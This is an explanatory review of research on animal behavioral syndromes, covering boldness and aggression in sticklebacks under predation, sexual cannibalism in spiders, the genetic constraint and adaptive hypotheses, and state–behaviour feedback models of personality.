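*Exploring the genetics of nestling personality traits in a wild passerine bird* (2012) compared phenotypic correlations in blue tit nestlings with genetic correlations, which contribute to correlations among individuals. Taken together, the phenotypic correlations approximated the genetic ones adequately. But for docility and aggression during handling, the phenotypic correlation was −0.46 and the genetic one −0.75. The phenotypic correlation was closer to zero because the residuals correlated at only −0.38, and residual variation accounted for 57.5% of the variance in aggression and 69.9% of the variance in docility.

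## Boldness and aggression in sticklebacks with and without predators

The best-known behavioral syndrome is a correlation between boldness toward predators and aggression toward rivals in the three-spined stickleback. This fish is a few centimeters long and lives in coastal waters, lakes and streams across the Northern Hemisphere. Breeding males defend territories, so their fights are easy to observe. Some lakes and ponds contain fish that eat sticklebacks and others don't, so researchers can also study whether predators affect the correlation.

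*State-behaviour feedbacks between boldness and food intake shape escape responses in fish* notes that researchers often measure boldness by how long an animal stays away from a refuge or how soon it resumes an activity after a disturbance. Another common measure is predator inspection, in which a stickleback approaches a predator and looks at it, usually through a transparent barrier. When researchers gave the same guppies different boldness tests, the results disagreed, so two stickleback studies of "boldness" may not have measured the same trait.

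### The correlation in different populations

In 1976 Felicity Huntingford found that male sticklebacks that were bolder toward a predator also tended to be more aggressive toward rivals. Approaching a predator and attacking a rival have different risks and benefits, so it was not obvious why the same males should do both.

In *Development of behavioural differences between individuals and populations of sticklebacks* (2004), Bell and Stamps followed sticklebacks as they grew. According to Smith and Blumstein's (2012) summary, the behavior of fish from a population that had evolved under heavy predation fluctuated during development, but the correlations between behaviors remained stable. A fish that became bolder with age would therefore tend to become more aggressive too. A syndrome can persist in a population even if individuals don't keep the same behavioral type for life.

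A year later Bell compared two North American populations and found the correlation in the one with more predators but not in the other. This comparison alone is weak evidence about predators, because two populations differ in many other ways. Even if predators had no effect, one population would probably show a stronger correlation by chance, and half the time it would be the one with more predators.

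Dingemanse and several colleagues extended the comparison to twelve Welsh populations in 2007. Dingemanse, Barber and Dochtermann (2020), in *Non-consumptive effects of predation*, recount that aggression, exploration and predator inspection were more tightly correlated in the six populations with a history of fish predation than in the six without one. Twelve populations allow a much better test than two. If predators made no difference, the six strongest correlations would all occur in the six populations with predators only once in 924 times. (A less complete separation would be weaker evidence.)

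However, nobody had assigned predators to these waters at random. Llyn Alaw, one of the Welsh sites, is a reservoir of about 3 square kilometers stocked with perch and rainbow trout. Cae Mawr, which has no predatory fish, is a pond of 214 square meters, less than a ten-thousandth of the size. Food, crowding and shelter could differ between two such places as much as danger does, and any of these might affect how behaviors are correlated.

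The correlation is also absent from some populations with many predators. Di-Poi, Lacasse and colleagues (2014), in *Extensive Behavioural Divergence following Colonisation of the Freshwater Environment in Threespine Sticklebacks*, bred fish from a predator-rich marine lagoon in British Columbia and from a lake where they presumed predation was lower. They raised the young without predators and tested 36 from each population. To measure aggression, they counted how often a fish bit a model intruder in 15 minutes. To measure boldness, they waited until the fish approached food, simulated an attack, and timed how long the fish took to resume feeding. They simulated the attack by either plunging a replica heron's head into the water or moving a model sculpin, a predatory fish, along the tank.

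The lake fish bit about four times as often as the marine fish, but the two populations did not differ detectably in boldness. Within each population, after correction for the number of tests, the only significant correlations were between different measures of the same behavior. A sample of 36 gives an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.45 or stronger, and the correction lowers that chance, so Di-Poi and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate syndrome. Their fish had also never met a predator. If sticklebacks need that experience to develop a correlation between boldness and aggression, laboratory-raised fish would not show it even if they came from a population that lives with predators.

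### Before and after exposure to trout

In *Exposure to predation generates personality in threespined sticklebacks* (2007), Bell and Sih measured each fish's boldness under predation risk and its aggression toward another stickleback. They then exposed the fish to live trout, which ate about half of them, and tested the survivors again. Boldness and aggression were uncorrelated before the exposure, but afterward bolder fish tended to be more aggressive.

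The trout could have produced this correlation by eating fish with certain combinations of traits, or the survivors could have changed their behavior. To see how to separate the two processes, suppose there are eight fish, two of each combination: bold and aggressive, bold and unaggressive, shy and aggressive, and shy and unaggressive. If we score each trait as 1 or 0, the correlation is zero. Trout then eat four of the fish.

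| What happens | Correlation in survivors' first scores | Correlation in survivors' second scores |
|---|---|---|
| Trout eat both shy, aggressive fish and one of each bold kind, and no survivor changes | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Trout eat one fish of each kind, and the surviving shy, aggressive fish stops being aggressive | 0 | 0.58 |

Both cases end with one bold, aggressive fish, one bold, unaggressive fish and two shy, unaggressive fish, so the second round of tests can't distinguish the cases without the survivors' scores from before they met the trout. If selective death explains the whole correlation, it will already be present in those earlier scores, but if the survivors changed, it will appear only in their later ones.

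Bell and Sih could make this comparison because they had marked the fish individually, and they concluded that both processes contributed. According to Dingemanse and colleagues, the fish became less aggressive on average but not less bold. They also changed rank in aggression but mostly kept their rank in boldness. In terms of reaction norms, individuals differed in how much their aggression changed in response to danger, and these changes meant that bolder fish tended to be more aggressive.

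The before-and-after design is stronger than a comparison of lakes because it compares the same fish at both times. But the correlation that appeared was raw, so a temporary state that affected both behaviors could have produced it. For example, survivors that a trout had recently chased or injured might be slower to take risks and less willing to fight until they recovered. Researchers would need to test the survivors repeatedly over a longer period to rule this out.

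Pearish (2019) later found that the effect of boldness and activity on sticklebacks' survival depended on their social environment. A combination of traits that gets a fish eaten in one group might therefore be safe in another.

### Hybrid families in ponds with trout

In *An experimental test of the effect of predation upon behaviour*, Miller, Samuk and Rennison (2016) studied sticklebacks that bred in large outdoor ponds with and without trout. The fish were hybrids of two types that live together in a few lakes in British Columbia. Limnetic sticklebacks eat plankton in open water, where they often meet cutthroat trout, while benthic sticklebacks eat invertebrates near the shore. Limnetics have more armor (spines and bony plates), swim higher in the water and are more inclined to shoal, or gather in groups. Hybrids can inherit combinations of these traits that are rare in the wild, so researchers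 can test whether predation favors some combinations over others.

In 2012 the team put five hybrid families into five pairs of ponds, with 21 to 31 fish per pond. Four families came from new crosses, and the fifth came from a small lake where hybrids had been breeding for about 29 generations. That September the team added two trout to one pond in each pair. The trout died the next summer, and the team replaced them with three new ones in September 2013. In November the team caught 12 adults per pond from the generation born that year. Trout had hunted the previous generation over the winter, but the tested fish had probably lived with trout for only a few months.

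Each fish spent about ten minutes alone in an unfamiliar tank, where a camera recorded how high it stayed, how soon it entered the upper half and how far it swam. After a 15-minute rest, it spent another ten minutes in a tank with ten sticklebacks behind a screen at one end and two at the other. The team measured how long the fish stayed near the larger group, and later measured its armor. None of the tests involved a predator or a fight.

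Fish from ponds with and without trout did not differ significantly in any of these behaviors. Across all the ponds, fish with more pelvic armor swam higher in the water, as limnetic sticklebacks do (correlation 0.26, interval 0.07 to 0.44). The correlation between dorsal spines and distance swum was about as strong. Neither correlation was detectably stronger in the trout ponds (P = 0.812 and 0.625). Because the correlations persisted through about 30 generations of interbreeding in the fifth family, Miller and colleagues suspect that the same genes, or genes close together on a chromosome, affect both armor and behavior.

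Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment had limited statistical power. Power was very low for the correlations. They compared the five pairs of ponds with a test that ranks the differences within pairs. If trout have no effect, each pair is equally likely to differ in either direction, so all five will differ in the same direction with a probability of 2/32, or 0.0625. This is the lowest P value the test can produce with five pairs, so the result would have missed the usual threshold of 0.05 even if every trout pond had shown a stronger correlation than its partner. Each pond's correlation also came from at most 12 fish, so its standard error was about 0.3.

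The trout had indirect effects too. Ponds with trout had fewer sticklebacks, and these sticklebacks ate more food from the bottom and shore. This could have favored benthic traits and offset any selection by the trout for limnetic ones.

### Perceived danger without deaths

Dingemanse and colleagues (2020) isolated the effect of perceived danger, using the same data as the earlier study of reaction norms in more than 1,000 sticklebacks of known parentage. They bred 84 families in the laboratory from Llyn Alaw and Cae Mawr fish and split each family between a high-risk and a low-risk tank.

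From the age of about four weeks, the high-risk fish saw a live perch for 30 minutes every other day. Every four days, the researchers also added water from a perch's tank and chased the fish with a model perch for two minutes. The low-risk fish saw a stone instead of a perch, received ordinary water and had a bare metal rod moved through their tank. No perch ate any of the fish. At about seven weeks, the researchers tested each fish's exploration of a new tank, shoaling with an unfamiliar stickleback, and inspection of a live perch behind a transparent barrier.

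Because the fish came from known families, the researchers could estimate genetic correlations, which measure whether relatives that inherit a tendency toward one behavior also inherit a tendency toward another. Perceived danger did not strengthen these correlations in either population. But it did change how the families ranked, so correlations were weaker between treatments than within a treatment. A family's behavior under low risk was therefore a weaker guide to its behavior under high risk than to its other behavior under low risk.

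This result seems to conflict with the tighter correlations in wild Welsh populations that live with predators. Dingemanse and colleagues suggest that the wild pattern might come from nongenetic influences. Suppose two behaviors each have a heritability of 0.3 and a genetic correlation of 0.5, which contributes 0.15 to the raw correlation. In a lake with predators, fish at the edge of a shoal may perceive more danger than fish in the middle and adjust both behaviors. If this raises the nongenetic correlation from 0 to 0.5, the raw correlation rises from 0.15 to 0.50, although the genetic correlation hasn't changed. In the laboratory, all fish in a treatment faced the same threat, so this source of variation was largely absent. (The nongenetic part can include lasting effects of experience, so such a correlation could still be a syndrome.)

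### Comparing the experiments

| | Dingemanse and colleagues (2020) | Miller and colleagues (2016) | Bell and Sih (2007) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predators | Perch that could not eat the fish | Trout living in half the ponds | Trout that ate about half the fish |
| Comparison | Siblings in high-risk and low-risk tanks | Related fish in paired ponds | The same fish before and after |
| Traits | Exploration, shoaling, predator inspection, body shape and spine length | Swimming height and distance, shoaling, armor | Boldness, aggression |
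| Type of correlation | Genetic | Raw | Raw |
| Effect of predators on correlations | No strengthening | No detectable strengthening | A correlation appeared |

Neither of the later experiments measured aggression, so neither tested the correlation that Bell and Sih found. Miller and colleagues asked whether trout strengthen the link between behavior and armor, which could stay the same while boldness and aggression become correlated. A frightened fish may become less aggressive within days, but its spines don't shrink. Behavioral change in the survivors, one of the two processes in Bell and Sih's experiment, is therefore less able to alter a correlation with armor than one between boldness and aggression.

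The experiments count against the broader claim that predators strengthen correlations among all the traits involved in avoiding them. The 2020 result is the more informative of the two negative results because it comes from a large sample and two populations, but it can't show what happens when predators kill selectively. The pond experiment did include predation, but its design made an effect on correlations almost impossible to establish. The evidence that predators link boldness with aggression comes mainly from Bell and Sih's experiment and from comparisons between wild populations. Those comparisons use raw correlations, and the lakes differ in ways other than predation, so other explanations are possible.

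### How stable boldness is over time

A syndrome also requires boldness to differ consistently among individuals, and later studies give mixed results on whether it does. *Sex-Differences and Temporal Consistency in Stickleback Fish Boldness* (King, Fürtbauer and colleagues, 2013) found that the time a fish spent exploring outside cover on one day correlated with the time it spent outside cover on another. Males spent more time in the open than females. In a sample of both sexes, this difference alone could make boldness correlate with anything else that males do more.

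Boldness can be less consistent after fish have lived in a group. *Recent social conditions affect boldness repeatability in individual sticklebacks* (2016) compared fish housed alone, alone for part of the time, or in groups of four. Each fish then took the same boldness test twice, on its own. Boldness was much more repeatable in fish that had lived alone than in those from groups, whose repeatability was not significant. The researchers had expected this, because fish from groups might still be adjusting to isolation and showing the influence of their former companions. The higher figure may better describe lasting differences between the fish, but wild sticklebacks often live in groups, so the lower one may be closer to how consistently they behave in nature.

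*Effects of early predation and social cues* (2024) reports even less stability. Researchers raised sticklebacks with or without a threat of predation and in groups of different sizes, then tested them twice. Activity was repeatable, but predator avoidance and the tendency to stay near other fish were not. The size of the group a fish grew up in affected its predator avoidance, but the early threat of predation had no detectable effect on it.

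Adult experience can also change boldness. In *Personality traits change after an opportunity to mate* (2020), Monestier and Bell first confirmed that female sticklebacks differed consistently in risk-taking. They then compared females that mated, females that experienced courtship without mating, and a control group. Females became less willing to take risks after either mating or courtship alone. Most freshwater sticklebacks live only one year (Stein, 2016), so a change that lasts through the breeding season would cover much of a fish's adult life.

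## Whether correlated behaviors are adaptations or constraints

Biologists have two main explanations for correlations between behaviors. According to the constraint hypothesis, shared genes, shared hormones or limited plasticity link the behaviors, so a tendency that helps an animal in one context may harm it in another. According to the adaptive hypothesis, natural selection favors particular combinations of behaviors, so correlations should appear only where those combinations improve survival or reproduction.

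The hypotheses also differ on the genetics. A single gene may affect both boldness and aggression (pleiotropy), but separate genes can also produce a genetic correlation. If predators spare mainly fish that are both bold and aggressive or both shy and peaceful, genes for boldness and genes for aggression will tend to occur together in the survivors, an association called linkage disequilibrium. When the survivors mate at random, their offspring inherit new combinations, and the association roughly halves each generation unless selection restores it.

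| What to compare | Constraint hypothesis | Adaptive hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| The correlation in different populations of a species | Much the same everywhere | Different where selection favors other combinations |
| Average behavior of different populations | Bolder populations are also more aggressive | Bolder populations need not be more aggressive |
| The correlation after generations of random mating without selection | Persists | Weakens quickly |

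Sih and colleagues set out the first two predictions and cited early evidence for each side. Among 13 tadpole species, those that were more active without predators were also more active with each of three predators, as the constraint hypothesis predicts. In sticklebacks, however, Bell found that boldness and aggression were related differently within populations than between them. Both hypotheses can also be partly right, because pleiotropy may cause part of a genetic correlation and linkage disequilibrium the rest, as Royauté, Hedrick and Dochtermann (2020) point out in *Behavioural syndromes shape evolutionary trajectories via conserved genetic architecture*.

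### Spiders that kill potential mates

Some females of the raft spider, a European fishing spider, attack every male they meet and so leave no offspring. This looks like a clear case of constraint. In 1997, Arnqvist and Henriksson found that females did not produce more eggs if they ate more as adults, and that neither hunger nor a lack of sperm predicted their attacks. They attributed the attacks to genetic constraints that carry juvenile voracity over into adulthood, an explanation biologists now call the aggressive-spillover hypothesis.

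For this to be true, voracity has to benefit juveniles, persist into adulthood and be correlated with attacks on males, and those attacks have to harm the female more than they benefit her. In *Precopulatory sexual cannibalism in fishing spiders (Dolomedes triton)*, Johnson and Sih (2005) tested most of these conditions in a North American relative. They followed 60 females from the last weeks before maturity until death and timed how soon each one attacked crickets and courting males. They also prodded each spider to simulate a predator and timed how long it hid underwater.

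Females attacked in 32% of courtship trials and killed the male in 46% of those attacks. Juvenile voracity correlated at 0.38 with adult voracity and at 0.35 with attacks on males. Females that attacked males sooner also tended to spend less time underwater after a fright (0.24). Females in poor condition were no more likely to attack, and those that ate more males did not have more offspring, so hunger was not a good explanation for the attacks here either.

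The benefit to juveniles seems small, though. Juvenile voracity correlated at 0.92 with feeding rate, feeding rate at 0.23 with adult size, and adult size at 0.50 with number of offspring. If voracity affected offspring only through these steps, the two would correlate at about 0.92 × 0.23 × 0.50 = 0.11. Johnson and Sih also left open whether attacks reduce a female's fertility. If they don't, the behavior isn't maladaptive, since a female that attacks one male may still mate with the next.

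Several later studies found no spillover. Golobinek, Gregorič and Kralj-Fišer (2021), in *Body Size, Not Personality, Explains Both Male Mating Success and Sexual Cannibalism*, studied Mediterranean black widows. Females differed consistently in voracity, but the more voracious ones were no more likely to attack or eat their mates. Females tended to attack males that were small relative to themselves. With 30 mating trials, the study had roughly a 40% chance of missing a correlation as strong as Johnson and Sih's. But the paper also describes a follow-up on the raft spider itself, in which the size difference again predicted attacks and voracity did not. A news report by Ja (2015), *Female sex cannibals not angry, just picky, spider study finds*, presents the raft spider's attacks as a way for females to test mates.

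Kralj-Fišer and colleagues (2012) also found that females aggressive toward prey were no more likely to attack males, and that less aggressive males were attacked more often. In the wolf spider *Lycosa tarantula*, *Sexual Cannibalism* (2008) reports that males are nutritious prey and that most females that ate a male had already mated, so they lost little by eating him.

*Effects of male and female personality on sexual cannibalism* cites three studies with some support for spillover and three against it. Kralj-Fišer led all three negative studies and co-wrote the black widow study, so these results are not fully independent. Still, the raft spider result removes much of the support that came from the species that inspired the hypothesis. Spillover may occur in some spiders, but it does not explain mate-killing in general.

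### Decision rules or syndromes

If females choose which males to attack, they may be following a rule that suits the situation. This possibility is central to *Behavioral syndromes versus darwinian algorithms* (2004), an exchange of letters in which Bryan Neff and Paul Sherman debate Sih, Bell and Johnson. A Darwinian algorithm is an evolved decision rule that turns cues about the situation into behavior, such as attacking small males and accepting large ones. Such a rule could still produce harmful behavior if the cues were misleading, for instance in a laboratory where males arrive far more often than in nature.

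Sih and colleagues based their case for syndromes on suboptimal behavior, such as the risks that the most active salamander larvae take near fish. In their view, a biologist who studies feeding and predator avoidance separately will miss the reason for such behavior.

The two views make different predictions about individuals. If all females follow the same rule, those in the same circumstances should behave alike, but if there is a syndrome, some should still be bolder or more aggressive than others. *Fear, food, sex and parental care* tested both possibilities in the North American fishing spider. It found some evidence that spiders adjust their boldness to the context, and strong evidence that an individual's boldness in one context predicts its boldness in others.

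The same spiders can follow a shared rule and show a syndrome. In terms of reaction norms, the rule describes the population's average response, and the syndrome describes how individuals differ from that average. A rule that also depends on an animal's own size or energy reserves could produce lasting differences between individuals without any constraint.

### When limited plasticity pays

Even limited plasticity may be an adaptation, because flexibility has drawbacks. Sih and colleagues draw on general models of plasticity, in which flexible animals spend effort gathering information, respond too late or misread the situation.

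Suppose a predator is present half the time. A prey animal gains 4 points from an hour in the open if there is no predator, loses 12 if there is one, and scores 0 for an hour in hiding. An animal that always judges the danger correctly averages 2 points an hour. If it misjudges a fraction e of the hours with a predator and the same fraction of those without, its average falls to 2 − 8e. Above an error rate of 25%, it would do better to hide all the time.

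A slow response has the same effect as an error. If predators come and go every 12 hours and the animal takes 3 hours to react to each change, it is wrong a quarter of the time and gains nothing from being flexible. If checking for predators also lowers the animal's score by 1 point an hour, an error rate of 12.5% is enough to cancel the benefit of flexibility.

An animal that hides when no predator is near may therefore be following the best available policy, even though hiding looks wasteful at the time. This explains why animals might be inflexible, but not why they differ, since the same policy would be best for every animal in the example.

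Dall and others, cited by Sih and colleagues, suggest that distinct types can coexist if flexibility has disadvantages or predictability is useful. For example, when animals watch one another's fights, one that always fights may deter challengers, and one that always gives way may avoid injury. Changing conditions may also preserve several types. In wild great tits, fast explorers had higher fitness when competition was intense, and slow explorers did better when it was relaxed.

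### How much genetic correlations could slow evolution

In *Behavioral syndromes as evolutionary constraints*, Dochtermann and Dingemanse (2013) estimated how much genetic correlations between behaviors reduce a population's ability to respond to selection. They searched about 900 articles and assembled 35 matrices of genetic variances and covariances from 15 studies, each matrix covering two to six behaviors. The animals included sticklebacks, great tits, dogs, mice and fruit flies.

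For each matrix they calculated autonomy, the share of genetic variation in one direction of change that is independent of the other directions, averaged over all directions. Suppose boldness and aggression have equal genetic variance and a genetic correlation of 0.6. If selection favors more aggression but holds boldness constant, it can act only on the variation in aggression not shared with boldness, which is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 of the total. Averaged over all directions, autonomy for these two behaviors is √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.80.

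With three or more behaviors, some changes can be impossible even if no two behaviors are perfectly correlated. If three behaviors each have a genetic variance of 1 and a genetic correlation of −0.5 with the other two, the genetic variance of their sum is 3 − 3 = 0. Selection could then change each behavior, but it couldn't increase all three at once.

Sampling error and unequal genetic variances can also reduce autonomy below 1. To correct for this, Dochtermann and Dingemanse simulated 1,000 data sets for each matrix, with the same sample size and variances but no true covariances, and divided the observed autonomy by the simulated average. For one stickleback population, this gave 0.455 / 0.939 = 0.485.

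The average corrected autonomy was 0.67, interpreted as a 33% reduction in the ability to respond to selection. By comparison, typical genetic correlations between body measurements convert to an autonomy of 0.87 (a 13% reduction), and those between traits such as growth and fertility convert to 0.82 (an 18% reduction). It is unclear whether behavior is more constrained than these traits, because the standard error of 0.08 gives a 95% interval of about 0.49 to 0.85, which includes 0.82 and almost reaches 0.87.

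The 33% is also a potential loss, averaged over every direction in which selection might act. If selection favors bold, aggressive animals, a positive genetic correlation between boldness and aggression helps both change. Since both pleiotropy and linkage disequilibrium produce genetic correlations, the size of the loss doesn't show which hypothesis is right.

### Crickets from four populations

Royauté and colleagues tried to separate the hypotheses by comparing genetic correlations across populations and generations. They collected about 50 female field crickets from each of four places in California, Arizona and New Mexico, and bred their descendants in the laboratory. They tested 946 crickets of known parentage, using seven measures of how soon each left a shelter and how it moved in an open arena and on paper soaked in gecko droppings.

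They concluded that the populations shared the same genetic structure and that average behavior had diverged along it, as the constraint hypothesis predicts. However, the direction with the most genetic variation was significantly correlated in only two of the six pairs of populations (0.89 and 0.77). The Las Cruces population's correlations with the other three were only 0.23 to 0.38, although the hypothesis predicts values near 1.

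The match between divergence and genetic structure is also weaker evidence than it appears. The populations' averages had diverged mainly in a direction that correlated at 0.85 with one of three shared genetic axes. Royauté and colleagues compared this correlation with those of random directions in seven dimensions, one for each measure. But three measures (time to leave the shelter and the two distances moved) account for nearly all of these axes. In three dimensions, a random direction would match one of three perpendicular axes at least this closely about 45% of the time.

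The comparison across generations is a more direct test. The crickets mated at random with respect to behavior, so linkage disequilibrium should have faded. By the last generation, the average absolute genetic correlation was 0.38 (interval 0.23 to 0.53), while the adaptive hypothesis predicted 0.18. Raw correlations hardly changed either. This favors pleiotropy or genes so close together on a chromosome that they are usually inherited together. But by the researchers' own scale, the evidence for the genetic difference was only moderate. The last generation had just 163 crickets, and sampling error keeps an average of absolute values above zero even when the true correlations have vanished. Royauté and colleagues acknowledge that this result is not conclusive on its own without replicate breeding lines.

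Similar selection in all four places could also have produced similar correlations. Royauté and colleagues consider this unlikely because the sites are up to about 1,500 km apart and differ in climate, predators and parasites. The same team reports in *Sex-specific behavioral syndromes allow the independent evolution of behavioral dimorphism* that syndromes can differ between the sexes, which leaves males and females freer to evolve different behavior. A strong constraint within one sex may therefore not apply to the whole species.

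### Slow change, permanent limits and a decisive experiment

The correlation between boldness and aggression differs between stickleback populations. This is evidence against a permanent constraint, because an unbreakable correlation would be the same everywhere, but a constraint could still slow evolution. With a genetic correlation of 0.6, aggression can evolve independently of boldness at 64% of the unconstrained rate, so a change that would otherwise take 100 generations takes about 156. Populations separated for thousands of generations could still differ greatly. The correlation itself can also evolve, for example if selection favors other genes that weaken a pleiotropic gene's effect on one of the behaviors.

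Dochtermann and Dingemanse think the rapid appearance and loss of correlations in sticklebacks suggest linkage disequilibrium, but they note that genes whose effects depend on the environment could produce the same pattern. Raw correlations can also change without genetic change, as Dingemanse and colleagues suggested for the wild Welsh fish. In two lizard species, by contrast, experimentally changing hormones greatly altered both behavior and body form, which supports pleiotropy.

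Dochtermann and Dingemanse recommend testing whether linkage disequilibrium or pleiotropy causes a correlation by artificially selecting against it. In a species where boldness and aggression are positively correlated, researchers would breed the animals that are both very aggressive and very shy. Their descendants should soon combine high aggression with shyness if linkage disequilibrium causes the correlation, but progress should be slow if pleiotropy does. Researchers would need several selected lines, and randomly mated lines for comparison, because small populations also change by chance.

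In an earlier experiment on great tits, four generations of selection for fast or slow exploration also produced birds that were bolder or shyer. Either mechanism could produce this change, so the experiment could not distinguish between them. Selecting for birds that are both fast and shy would be more informative. If their descendants moved partway toward that combination and then stopped changing, both mechanisms would probably be involved.

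## How internal state and behavior can sustain each other

Animals that follow the same decision rule can still differ consistently in behavior if the rule depends on a feature that differs between them and changes slowly. Suppose every fish in a lake feeds in open water if it is big enough to escape a pike, and otherwise stays in the weeds. The big fish will be consistently bold and the small ones consistently shy for as long as their sizes differ. Biologists call this state-dependent personality. An animal's state is any feature that affects which behavior benefits it most, such as its size, energy reserves or experience. *Animal personality and state–behaviour feedbacks* (Sih, Mathot and colleagues, 2014) also counts features of the animal's surroundings, such as its parasites or the behavior of its companions. One state can affect several behaviors at once. If big fish also win more fights,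 the same rule-following population will have a syndrome that links boldness with aggression.

Wolf, van Doorn and colleagues (2013) argue in *The Evolution of Animal Personalities* that differences in state only partly explain differences in behavior unless we also know why animals differ in state and why those differences last. Some differences come from luck, as when one animal finds a rich food source and another picks up a parasite. Others come from competition. In some foraging groups, certain animals search for food and others take what the searchers find. Each role works better when fewer animals adopt it, so both persist. Genetically identical animals could even take up the roles at random, each with, say, a 30% chance of becoming a searcher.

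It is harder to explain why the differences last. An adult's skeleton hardly changes, but its energy reserves can change within a day, so high reserves might explain why a fish is bold one morning but not why it is bold all year. Dingemanse and Wolf suggest that feedback could explain lasting differences, because an animal's behavior also changes its state.

### Positive and negative feedback

In positive feedback, a bold fish gets more food and grows bigger or stronger, which makes boldness safer, so it stays bold. A weak fish has to hide, so it eats little and stays weak. In negative feedback, a hungry fish takes risks to feed, but once it is well fed it has more to lose and becomes cautious. It then eats less than its hungry neighbors, so they catch up.

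Sih and colleagues describe both with the same pair of equations. Without the random terms, they are:

sₜ = sₜ₋₁ + p × bₜ₋₁
bₜ = q × sₜ

Here s is the animal's state and b is its boldness at time t, both measured from the population average. p is the effect of boldness on later state, and q is the effect of state on boldness. Substituting the second equation into the first shows that each step multiplies the state by 1 + pq. Differences from the average therefore grow if pq is positive and shrink if it is negative.

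Sih and colleagues use illustrative effects of size 0.3 and two fish whose states start at +0.1 and −0.1. If p and q are both 0.3, the first fish has a boldness of 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, which adds 0.3 × 0.03 = 0.009 to its state and brings it to 0.109. If food makes the fish cautious instead, q is −0.3, so its boldness is −0.03 and its state falls to 0.091.

| Step | Gap in state, positive feedback | Gap in state, negative feedback |
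|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 1.12 | 0.03 |

After 20 steps, the gap is more than five times its original size under positive feedback and about 85% smaller than its original size under negative feedback. With time as the environment, the fish's reaction norms spread apart under positive feedback and converge under negative feedback.

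Differences between real fish can't grow forever, because a fish can only get so big and some behavior can change only early in life. While the loop is running, state and boldness change together within each fish. When it stops, that within-individual correlation disappears, but a stable correlation among individuals remains. In the simple equations, every fish above the average moves to one extreme and every fish below it moves to the other. It is still an open question why real populations don't split into two types.

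Negative feedback can still produce repeatable behavior over short periods. If chance differences in feeding keep changing each fish's state while negative feedback reduces the differences between fish, then with the values above, a fish's state correlates at 0.91 with its state one step later, but at only 0.15 with its state 20 steps later. A researcher who tested the fish twice in quick succession could find high repeatability, but would find almost none if the second test came at the end of the season.

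Whether feedback is positive or negative depends on the species and its circumstances. Larger jumping spiders escape predators more easily, while heavier blackcaps (small songbirds) escape less easily. Salamander larvae with wide mouths can eat other larvae, which makes them grow and widens their mouths further, but predators can break this loop by making the cannibals less active. Checking other feeding places can produce either kind of feedback. When starvation is unlikely, only well-fed animals can spare the time to do it, and what they learn keeps them well fed, but when starvation is close, the hungriest animals have to search, and what they find lets them catch up.

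An experimenter can tell positive from negative feedback by changing an animal's state and watching how long its behavior stays changed. A week of extra food, for example, should have a lasting effect on boldness under positive feedback and a temporary one under negative feedback. Sih and colleagues also warn against routinely correcting behavioral data for body size or energy reserves. If size keeps some fish bold, the correction will remove the differences the researcher is trying to explain.

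### The asset-protection model

The best-known model of state-dependent personality uses an animal's expected future offspring as its state. It relies on the principle of asset protection, which is that an animal with more future offspring at stake should take fewer risks. *Life-history trade-offs favour the evolution of animal personalities* (Wolf, van Doorn and Leimar, 2007) applies this principle to animals that can breed in two successive years. An animal that explores its habitat thoroughly in the first year breeds less that year than one that explores superficially, but has better prospects for the next. Thorough explorers therefore expect more future offspring, so they should be shyer toward predators and less aggressive toward rivals than superficial explorers.

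In this model a single early decision links boldness with aggression, although no gene has to affect both. Wolf and colleagues showed mathematically that such personalities are stable under a wide range of assumptions. In the most detailed version, many genes influence behavior and animals vary continuously instead of forming two types, according to National Geographic's *The evolution of animal personalities*.

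McElreath, Luttbeg and colleagues (2007), in *Evolution of animal personalities*, objected that asset protection is a negative feedback that should make animals more alike over time. Animals with few assets take risks, and those that survive gain assets worth protecting.

Suppose a risky act has a 5% chance of killing an animal and adds 0.3 expected offspring if the animal survives. An animal that can otherwise expect 4 future offspring should take the risk, because 0.95 × 4.3 = 4.09, but one that can expect 10 should not, because 0.95 × 10.3 = 9.79. Ignoring the value of later opportunities, the risk is worth taking only for animals that expect fewer than 5.7 future offspring.

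If the act gains the animal a better territory worth 0.3 offspring in later years, its expected future offspring rise from 4 to 4.3. After six such acts they reach 5.8, and the animal becomes cautious. About 26% of the bold animals will have died by then, and the survivors will behave like the others. But if the animal has the extra offspring immediately, its expected future offspring stay at 4, and it should take the same risk next time.

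Wolf and colleagues made essentially this point in their published reply. Only gains that an animal invests in its future count as assets, so risky behavior whose gains go to immediate breeding doesn't reduce the differences. Feedback could even be positive if boldness harms an animal's future prospects, for example by exposing it to parasites. Both effects in the equations above would then be negative, so their product would be positive.

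The two sides also disagreed about long-lived animals. McElreath and colleagues accepted that differences could last if life is too short for assets to change much, or if early decisions have very large consequences, but they thought neither condition fitted stable personalities in humans. Wolf and colleagues answered that animals repeatedly make decisions such as how thoroughly to explore, so they can rebuild differences as well as lose them. They agreed that some animals should become cautious as they acquire assets, and cited hover wasps, which stop taking risks when they are close to inheriting the breeding position in their nest.

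The predicted link between boldness and aggression also disappears if fights matter much more to an animal's success than encounters with predators. McElreath and colleagues reproduced the model and found that every animal was then shy toward predators, because a bold animal risked dying before it could collect the large rewards from fighting. The animals still differed in aggression, but they did not differ in boldness, so the two traits could not be correlated.

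So asset protection can maintain personality, but the principle alone doesn't tell us whether it will. That depends on whether bold animals turn their gains into immediate offspring or better prospects, which researchers would have to measure in each species. (The pace-of-life hypothesis extends this reasoning to links between behavior, growth and lifespan.)

### How much measured states explain

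If state-dependent personality is common, animals that differ in behavior should also differ in state. In a 2018 meta-analysis, Niemelä and Dingemanse found that more aggressive, bold, exploratory or active animals tended to have higher metabolic rates, higher hormone levels and larger bodies. But state and behavior shared only about 5% of the among-individual variance, equivalent to an among-individual correlation of roughly 0.22. For a behavior with a repeatability of 0.37, this is about 2% of the behavior's total variance.

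The low figure doesn't rule out the theory. Personality might depend on several states, and ten unrelated ones that each explained 5% of the variation would together explain half of it. Effects could also be nonlinear, or the important states could be external ones such as social rank. Many of the tests were also poor, since only 22% of the studies that claimed to estimate associations at the level of individuals did so, and most of the others presumably mixed in within-individual variation. Still, metabolism, hormones and size, the states theorists had proposed most often, leave nearly all of the variation unexplained.

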